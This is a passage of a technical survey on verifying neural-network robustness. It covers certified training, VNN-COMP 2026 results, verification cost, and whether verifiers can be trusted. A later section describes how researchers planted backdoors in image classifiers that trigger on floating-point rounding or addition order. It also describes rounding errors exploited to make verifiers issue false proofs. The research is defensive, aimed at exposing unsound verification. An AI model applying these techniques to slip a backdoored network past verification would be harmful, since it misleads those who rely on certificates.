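All of these are ReLU networks. SortNet, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, does much better at 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%, but worse in the other two columns.

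### Which gains survive fair tuning

Each training method has many settings, and researchers have usually tuned their own method until one result beat the earlier ones. CTBench made the comparison fairer by searching a grid of settings for every method, and most of the certified accuracies rose. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the certified accuracies of all the methods except CROWN-IBP were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other.

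Kaulen and colleagues point out that CTBench tuned its methods for certified accuracy alone, which often lowered ordinary accuracy. For each method, they searched for settings where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling, using an automated search that tried 300 settings per method and benchmark. The table shows the results they chose for comparison with CTBench, in the same format as above.

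| Method, retuned | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18%, 55.99% | 50.98%, 35.35% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33%, 60.94% | 52.47%, 34.41% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15%, 64.44% | 56.06%, 34.26% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

At small radii, training with a mix of attacks and bounds works better than training with bounds alone. At 2/255, MTL-IBP beats IBP by more than 8 points in certified accuracy and more than 10 in ordinary accuracy, and the gains on TinyImageNet are similar.

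At radius 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved. Retuned IBP, a method from 2018, reaches 35.35%, and AD-CERT, the best ReLU result in either table, reaches 35.84%. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a percentage point as insignificant because repeated training runs vary by about that much. The newer methods are a few points higher in ordinary accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all certify about 94%.

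Kaulen and colleagues retuned MTL-IBP and reached 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, about 2.5 points above AD-CERT at nearly the same ordinary accuracy. This makes the records of CC-DIST and AD-CERT look weaker, but Kaulen and colleagues did not retune these two teacher-based methods, which might also improve.

De Palma provides better evidence for using a teacher, having trained networks with and without one in the same code, six times each. At 2/255, the teacher raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Both gains were larger than the variation between runs. At 8/255, only ordinary accuracy clearly improved.

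It is less clear which teacher-based method is better. Melis and colleagues ran AD-CERT and CC-DIST with the same teacher and found that AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.4 points higher. But their CC-DIST network reached 59.80%, while De Palma had reported 64.60% for CC-DIST, so most of the 5.4-point gap probably comes from the set-up rather than the method. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher could narrow the gap.

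All the figures in both tables are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on a separate fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the test results were almost always worse. (Holding those images back also leaves fewer to train on, which may explain part of the drop.)

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

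Certified training makes a network less accurate on unaltered images than adversarial training does, and the size of the gap depends on the data and the radius. In the table at the start of this section, the gap is 3.4 points on TinyImageNet, 6.7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 12.1 on the reduced ImageNet and 23.0 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On MNIST it is negligible. At radius 0.3, Melis and colleagues measured a drop from 99.43% to 98.85%, and the certified network did slightly better under attack than its teacher.

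Accuracy under attack also falls in the other cases, by 2 to 7 points. The adversarially trained networks may therefore be more robust, even though nobody can prove it. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a developer can choose between a network that is 78% accurate and robust on at most 42% of images, with no useful lower bound, and one that is 55% accurate and provably robust on about 36%. The second network misclassifies almost half of all unaltered images, which would be unacceptable in most applications. The tradeoff is much better at 2/255, where giving up 7 points of ordinary accuracy provides a guarantee on more than 60% of images.

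Comparing the best networks of each kind makes the gap look even larger. The RobustBench leader classifies more CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255 than networks with certified training for that radius do without any attack. It is also far larger than the seven-layer networks that certified training normally uses.

Putting too much weight on the bound during training can lower certified accuracy as well as accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT on TinyImageNet with eight values of α, the weight on the bound, between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α fell, accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, but it dropped sharply once the bound had too little influence.

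### When the verifier does not match the training

A network trained to do well under one relaxation may not look robust under another. Raghunathan and colleagues noted in 2018 that the relaxations of the time were loose on networks not trained against them. Their own earlier certification method worked much less well on Wong and Kolter's networks, and the reverse was also true.

Maleki and Adibi measured how training affects verification at radius 0.1, using two MNIST networks with the same architecture. One was trained with a semidefinite bound on its gradient, and the other with Wong and Kolter's linear bound.

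| Training | Proved by linear verifier | Proved by semidefinite verifier | Accuracy limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| Linear bound | 82% | 88% | 88% |

From the linear verifier alone, one would conclude that the second network is about twice as robust as the first. In fact they are almost equally robust, as the semidefinite verifier shows. (Its relaxation differs from the one used in training, so it didn't favour the first network in that way.)

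A mismatch can also reverse the ranking of training methods. Kaulen and colleagues retrained four CIFAR-10 networks with published settings for 2/255 and checked them with CROWN, without branch and bound. CROWN proved 53.97% of images robust for CROWN-IBP, 53.21% for IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR, which makes the two older methods, CROWN-IBP and IBP, look best. But the original MTL-IBP and SABR papers used complete verifiers and reported certified accuracies of about 63%. The CROWN-IBP and IBP networks can't reach that with any verifier, because attacks cut their accuracy to below 58%.

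This objection matters for comparisons between networks, but it does not undermine the certificates. A sound verifier that is poorly suited to a network can fail to certify inputs on which the network is robust, but every certificate it does issue is correct. Researchers can make comparisons fairer by using a complete verifier or several different relaxations, and by reporting accuracy under attack alongside certified accuracy so that readers can see any large gap between the two.

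Deshmukh and colleagues dispute the usual view that certified training makes networks easier to verify. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.006, they report verified accuracies of 67% after PGD training and 1% after IBP training. However, they trained the PGD network for a radius of 8/255 and the IBP network for 2/255, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Their MNIST results also raise doubts, because the IBP network's verified accuracy rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at radius 0.08, although any image that is robust at the larger radius must also be robust at the smaller one.

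### Retraining on counterexamples

A verifier can also contribute to training by finding adversarial examples that an attack missed. PGD missed adversarial examples for many images on Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST network at radius 0.4. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds one for each of these images, and the developer can add those examples to the training data with the correct labels.

Fixing one counterexample may leave others. In the two-unit network with the constant 1.5, Reluplex found the adversarial example (1, 0.5), where h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0.5. Training could correct the answer there by changing the weight of h₂ in B's score from 1 to −0.1, which raises the margin from −0.5 to 0.05. But at (1, 1), h₂ is 0, so the margin is still −0.5. The developer therefore has to verify the network again after every round of retraining, also because earlier certificates apply only to the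 old weights.

Verifiers are too slow to replace PGD inside the training loop. At 10 seconds per image, one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take almost six days, and the 160 passes that De Palma used at 2/255 would take about two and a half years on one machine. Retraining on a verifier's counterexamples is therefore more realistic for small networks, or as a final repair on a limited set of inputs. The counterexamples should come from training images, because test images would inflate the final certified accuracy.

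## How large a network can be verified today, and at what cost?

Current verifiers can prove properties of a network with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but they often fail on one with 70,000. Size matters less than what the attacker may change, which operations the network contains and how its developers trained it. Most of the evidence comes from Ladner and colleagues' report on VNN-COMP 2026.

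### How the contest works

The contest calls each problem an instance and a set of related instances a benchmark. Participants vote on the benchmarks, and those that at least half support enter the regular track. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and an extended track had six others with 245 instances.

The people who propose a benchmark also set its time limits, which are supposed to total at most six hours per benchmark, though two benchmarks went over. The limits ranged from 20 seconds for a small text classifier to an average of 20 minutes for a very large image classifier. Across the whole regular track, they totaled 132 hours per tool.

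Each team chose one of three rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen tools, including the top eight, used a machine with 32 virtual processors and one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The results therefore show what a verifier can do on one modest machine, although a data centre could do more.

Tools earn no bonus for speed within the time limit. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400. A tool can score 100 without solving every instance. On the benchmark "Challenging Certified Training", the winner scored 100 by solving 38 of 60 instances, and the runner-up scored 86.8 by solving 33.

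### What the tools solved

The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 |

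The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the instances, including every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. One of those 13 was ACAS Xu, the set of aircraft networks on which Reluplex needed about 110 hours for a single rule in 2017. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds each.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple to show how far basic methods can go. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if all three fail. It solved 46% of the instances. Compared with α,β-CROWN, it found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. A standard attack is therefore enough for most of the counterexamples, while most of the proofs need something stronger, such as branch and bound. (SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card, which accounts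 for some of the difference.)

Almost a third of the instances behind the overall solve rates come from safeNLP, a benchmark that uses text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The winner solved all 1,080 safeNLP instances and SuperSimple solved 823. Without safeNLP, the winner's overall solve rate drops to 91% and SuperSimple's to 32%.

α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved, and 190 of them came from five benchmarks on the robustness of image classifiers, where it solved 77% of the instances. Most of the research addresses this problem, and it is where the best verifier still fails most often.

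### A verifier written with a coding agent

The runner-up, vibecheck, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines well-known techniques, including adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics cards, which its creators describe as "maybe new".

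It solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which builds on research papers going back to 2018, and it gave no wrong answers. On TinyImageNet it solved one more instance than the winner. The same university's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh with 1,378 instances, although it did not use a graphics card.

The result suggests that building a competitive verifier no longer takes a specialist team several years, at least when the methods are already public. But Wehbe and Bak are specialists, and Bak is one of the contest's organisers. Someone without their knowledge might not have got as far with the same agent.

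### Why parameter counts mislead

The next table compares some of the benchmarks. The third column gives the number of input values that may change.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may change | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet pictures | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
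| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the contest, but some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. Such a small change leaves most units fixed on or off, so the verifier has to relax few of them. α,β-CROWN proved 15 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took about 18 minutes each.

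The two-unit network, with its constant at 2.5, shows the effect of allowing fewer changes. On the full square, neither interval bound propagation nor the linear bound proves it robust. Now suppose that x₁ stays at 0 and only x₂ can change. Each hidden unit then outputs at most 1, and interval bound propagation gives

m(x) ≥ 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5

This is positive, so the fastest method proves the network robust. The linear bound is 1.5, the exact minimum. The network has the same number of parameters in both cases.

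The lattice networks are easy to verify for a similar reason. They have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input square into smaller squares. α,β-CROWN solved these instances in seconds.

The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had made them easier to verify by limiting them to two or three layers with three attention heads each. The attacker may change every pixel by 1/255, which is half the smallest radius that researchers usually test on CIFAR-10. Even so, the winner failed to resolve 77 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each. The verifier must also bound operations other than ReLU, such as the multiplications in the attention layers.

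Some tools can struggle to verify even a network with 275 parameters. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 properties, but on the 275-parameter drone controller it found 8 counterexamples and proved nothing. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 drone-controller instances. The drone-controller properties cover a whole ring of possible flight states instead of a small neighbourhood of one input, and the time limit was under 30 seconds per instance.

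Binarization can also make a network hard to verify. Another benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, but no tool proved robustness for any instance.

Apart from VGG-16, the main evidence about changes to every pixel comes from networks with a few million parameters or fewer. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18, a common image classifier with shortcuts between its layers. α,β-CROWN often needed only about 19 seconds to prove that this network was robust on an image. But the network's developers had used CROWN bounds during training, so a normally trained ResNet-18 would probably be much harder to verify.

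### Solve rates are not robustness rates

The 62% solve rate on the vision transformers was measured on a sample of hard cases. The benchmark leaves out images on which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts, as well as images that a method similar to CROWN could easily prove robust. The solve rate is therefore not the share of all images on which the transformers are robust. They classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

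The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also leave out images that plain CROWN can prove robust, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved none of their 400 instances. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites the networks in existing problems so that stable units become unstable. The rewritten networks give the same outputs but are harder to verify.

Challenging Certified Training shows how much the choice of instances affects the solve rate. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, and it solved 95% of the 60,000 instances. For each network, he then chose two instances that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. In the contest, α,β-CROWN solved only 63% of these 60 instances.

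Filtering can also hide mistakes. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances in about one second each, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not settle, but it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. The vision-transformer benchmark contains few or no known counterexamples, so a program that always returned "robust" would have scored just as well. ACT's result may be correct, but it needs independent confirmation. It also accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN missed a perfect total.

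Most users would get worse results than those in the contest, where teams may tune their tools' settings for each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed 7 of the 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, but it may do worse when a developer applies it to a new network with default settings. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no such tuning, solved 78%. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as a possible goal for future contests.

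### Comparison with 2025

The total scores from 2025 and 2026 are not comparable. The 2025 contest used the same scoring and the same choice of machines, but it had only 16 regular benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 1,600 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Seven tools took part, and α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

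NeuralSAT allows a rough comparison between the 2025 and 2026 contests, because both reports list the same version of it. Both contests also included CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. In 2026, NeuralSAT solved 137 CIFAR-100 instances and 136 TinyImageNet instances, while vibecheck solved 158 and 178. So on these two benchmarks, a tool that did not exist in 2025 clearly beat that year's runner-up. NeuralSAT's fall to fourth place overall exaggerates the change, because it lost all its points on two other benchmarks for wrong answers.

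It is harder to say how much α,β-CROWN itself improved. For 2025, its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. They report that it more than halved the problem size and the running time when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

The range of problems has also grown. VGG-16, ReluSplitter and a benchmark on electrical power grids were in the extended track in 2025 but received enough votes for the regular track in 2026. Participants have become more interested in these benchmarks, but not necessarily better at solving them, as only four tools solved any of the VGG-16 instances.

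### The cost of checking a whole test set

To report certified accuracy, a developer has to run the verifier on thousands of images, and the hardest ones take most of the time. Kaulen, for example, trained six networks with MTL-IBP, a recent certified training method. All six have the same basic seven-layer design, and the "wide" versions have more units per layer. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images.

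For every image that is neither certified nor timed out, either the network is wrong on the unaltered image or the verifier has found a counterexample. Robust accuracy therefore lies between these limits:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ certified accuracy + timeouts

The last column of the table gives the resulting range.

| Data and radius | Network | Unaltered images | Certified | Timeouts | Robust accuracy |
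|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

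The results at 2/255 do not show whether the standard or the wide network is more robust. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many images for the wide network. The wide network's robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 12.3 points lower than the standard network's to 8.6 points higher.

The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, but at 8/255 they are so narrow that the overlap hardly matters. The wide network's robustness there is somewhere between 2.2 points lower and 0.4 points higher than the standard network's.

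Producing these results also takes a lot of computing time. The 1,433 timeouts on the wide network at 2/255 add up to 16.6 days if one machine checks the images one after another. Across all six networks, the timeouts alone take almost 35 days without settling any images. A longer time limit would settle some of them, but each image that still timed out would take even longer. Kaulen argues that better certified training has little practical value if producing the certificates takes an unreasonable amount of computation.

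Kaulen and colleagues, in their study of certified training, add that fair comparisons between training methods already take so much computing power that perhaps only well-equipped groups can make them. They would like researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images. Certified accuracy would then measure ease of verification as well as robustness, because a robust network that is hard to verify scores lower under a short time limit. That is reasonable for a developer who needs certificates, since robustness that takes weeks to prove may be of little use.

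Results on the 60 contest instances drawn from these networks give some idea of how much the proofs still depend on computationally intensive methods. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 11 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also proved 27 instances robust, while SuperSimple, which has no branch and bound, proved none.

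## Can the verifier itself be trusted?

A verification method can be sound on paper and still give false answers in practice, where one program carries out the method and another runs the network. A "robust" answer can be false for three reasons:

- The verifier has a bug.
- The code is correct, but rounding errors in the verifier's calculations lead to a wrong conclusion.
- The verifier is right about the network as a mathematical formula, but the network that runs computes something slightly different.

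A wrong "robust" answer does more harm than a wrong "not robust" answer. Users can check a "not robust" answer by running the network on the reported counterexample, but a "robust" answer without a proof gives them nothing to check.

### Tests with known answers

Developers usually look for bugs by running several verifiers on the same problem. A counterexample from one tool exposes a false proof from another, but a false proof can go unnoticed when no other tool can solve the problem. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

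Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with hidden counterexamples whose locations they knew:

1. For each chosen input, they picked a random point in the perturbation set, some distance from the original, and a random wrong label.
2. They trained the network to give the wrong label at that point, but only by a small margin, since a large one makes the point easier for attacks to find.
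3. At the same time, they trained the network adversarially so that it would be right almost everywhere else. The two aims conflict, and training on only the newest attack points kept undoing earlier progress, so they reused points from several recent rounds.
4. They discarded an input if a stronger attack found a counterexample or if the network gave the right label at the planted point.

A verifier that answers "robust" for one of the remaining inputs is wrong. The collection has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It also includes ordinary inputs, so developers can't assume that "not robust" is always the right answer. In the version used in the 2025 competition, "not robust" was always right because every instance had a counterexample, according to the contest report by Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026, five tools each proved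 14 of the 60 instances.

SAT ReLU, another competition benchmark, is built from logic problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino generated 50 3-SAT formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, and turned each into a small network, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. One output shows whether the input satisfies the formula, and the other is positive unless every input value is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists only if the formula has a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, answered all 100 instances correctly in 2026. The networks have a single hidden layer of at most 700 units, so the benchmark doesn't test the code for convolutions or attention layers.

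### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count each tool's incorrect results and missing counterexamples together:

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a benchmark of distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
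| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had no errors. Many of the errors in the table may be bad counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate's total, for instance, is partly due to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

A low penalty count is also weak evidence of soundness, as SobolBox shows. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports "robust" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the contest awarded points for 204 of them and penalised the tool only twice. When tools disagree, a "robust" answer counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers, where they exist, to judge future contests.

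They also changed the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier contests allowed for rounding by accepting a counterexample that missed the specification by less than a fixed tolerance, which in effect enlarged the perturbation set. Suppose the constant in the two-unit network is 2.00001. The smallest margin on the square is then 0.00001, so the network is robust there. But at (1.00001, 0), just outside the square, the margin is −0.00001. With a tolerance, a tool that proved robustness and a tool that returned this point could both count as correct.

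Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output also meets the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any proof of the same property. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof lose no points. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the organisers' run also involves rounding.

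### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision uses 32 bits and keeps about 7 decimal digits, and double precision uses 64 bits and keeps about 16. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), single precision can store only even whole numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. This gives

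(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0
(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

The exact answer is 1. Double precision gives 1 for both sums but has the same problem at 2⁵³.

A network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the hardware, the software library and even how many inputs the computer processes at once. In the two-unit network, suppose that a developer replaces A's constant score of 2.5 with

1.5 + ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴)

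In exact arithmetic and in double precision, this is still 2.5, and the network is robust on the square. In single precision it is 1.5, and the network misclassifies (1, 1). A verifier that works in double precision would prove the network robust, but that conclusion would be false when the network runs in single precision.

### Exploiting small rounding errors

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, misled MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, without altering the networks. They used adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and worked in three steps:

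1. They darkened a natural image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, so that a change in brightness of less than one part in ten million made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find a point in that image's perturbation set where the margin was almost zero.
3. They made random changes of about 0.0000002 to that point, staying inside the set, until the network gave a wrong answer.

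The last step works because rounding makes the network's scores vary irregularly at that scale. Jia and Rinard tested five ways the PyTorch library computes convolutions. Each had its own pattern of rounding errors and so needed its own adversarial images. They also misled the CROWN verifier, this time with a network they constructed for the purpose.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding inside the verifier by building a network that causes numerical errors in the optimisation solvers some verifiers use. When Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity retested the network in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly still gave false proofs. Verifiers that rely on bound propagation, such as DeepPoly and β-CROWN, did not.

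### Networks that detect where they are running

Szász and colleagues then built networks that also defeat bound propagation. They started with an MNIST network that was 98.11% accurate and added a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the network give wrong answers when triggered. The trigger is a unit whose output depends on how the computer adds. One version uses a sum like the one above to detect the precision. With the backdoor active, accuracy fell to 0.11%.

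Three other versions detect the order of addition. The hardest for a verifier uses 512 ones:

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³

Adding from left to right in double precision gives 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor.

In the easiest version, changing how many images the network processes at once is enough to change the order of operations. With PyTorch on a graphics card, the network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

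Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A verifier passed only if it proved none of the images robust. None passed on the precision backdoor or the hardest order backdoor. All eight passed on the easiest order backdoor, and four passed on the medium one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck.

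The hardest order backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried. They argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because listing every order a complex system might use is very difficult. That is a fair demand when nobody knows where the network will run, but a developer who controls the hardware and software could rule out some orders.

### Does this affect ordinary networks?

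An ordinary network is unlikely to contain a weight of 2⁵³. Murray measured how much rounding matters in practice, using a Lipschitz-based certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally proved correct. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so a false certificate can only come from rounding in the network itself.

Murray found false certificates on normally trained networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates. Most images passed the certifier's check by a margin far larger than the possible rounding error.

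Murray then added 1,000,000 to the bias of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In single precision, the large numbers take up most of the available digits, so the rounding errors in the scores became about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the attack proved 24 of those certificates false. After similar changes to the other two networks, the attack refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers of false certificates could be higher.

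The risk from rounding therefore depends mostly on who supplied the network. For developers who trained their own, rounding is a minor concern at the usual radii. But Jia and Rinard point out that someone might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger, and the stranger could have chosen the weights to make the verifier produce false proofs.

### Allowing for rounding

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding outward, meaning lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting interval always contains the exact value. It also contains the value the network computes when it runs if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of addition as the network.

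If the order of addition differs, outward rounding may not help. In the sum with 512 ones, every step from left to right is exact, so the verifier's interval contains only 512 and misses 0, which another order can produce. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard in general. They expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of addition.

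A verifier that accounts for rounding can also lose many certificates as a result. GPUPoly is one such verifier, and when Murray tested it in single precision, it lost most of its certificates on most of the networks.

Murray's own method loses fewer. It adds one term to the usual Lipschitz check:

m(x) > L · ε + D

where D is a proven limit on how much rounding can affect the margin anywhere in the perturbation set. The method rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted and took milliseconds per input. It certified almost as many images as before on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not formally verified and could still contain bugs.

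Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks, which calculate with whole numbers, to avoid the problem. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the numbers stay within the range a computer can store.

### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, using tools made for ordinary software. These tools can model floating-point arithmetic exactly, so they can find errors that wouldn't occur in exact arithmetic. For example, the SoftSign activation function, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases mathematically, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

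In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the problems, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. The tools also could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For now, a developer who switches to them to avoid rounding problems would get fewer and less reliable answers.

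### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also output a proof of its result, so that users need to trust only the much simpler program that checks the proof. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof output to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree of cases like the one branch and bound produces, and each final case includes a short calculation showing that it contains no counterexample.

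Verifying the two-unit network with the constant 2.5 required three final cases. In the case where the first unit is on and the second is off, a counterexample would need x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.5. But the square requires x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, which add to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, a contradiction. The proof only has to record how many times to use each inequality, which is once each in this case. When both units are on, a counterexample would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.5, and using x₁ ≤ 1 twice rules that out. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

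The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and then does the additions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the numbers. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at that case and the user gets a warning.

The main drawback of proofs is their size. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof of robustness may have to cover an enormous number of cases, and Isac and colleagues note that short proofs for every robust network would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), storing the proof takes a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off any speed-ups that the proof format doesn't support. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to remove unnecessary steps, the best of which made proofs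 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

The checker needs to be trustworthy too. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so it could have had the same kinds of errors as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves that version correct. This is feasible because the checker is small, whereas Cordeiro and colleagues consider a full verifier too complex to verify in most cases.

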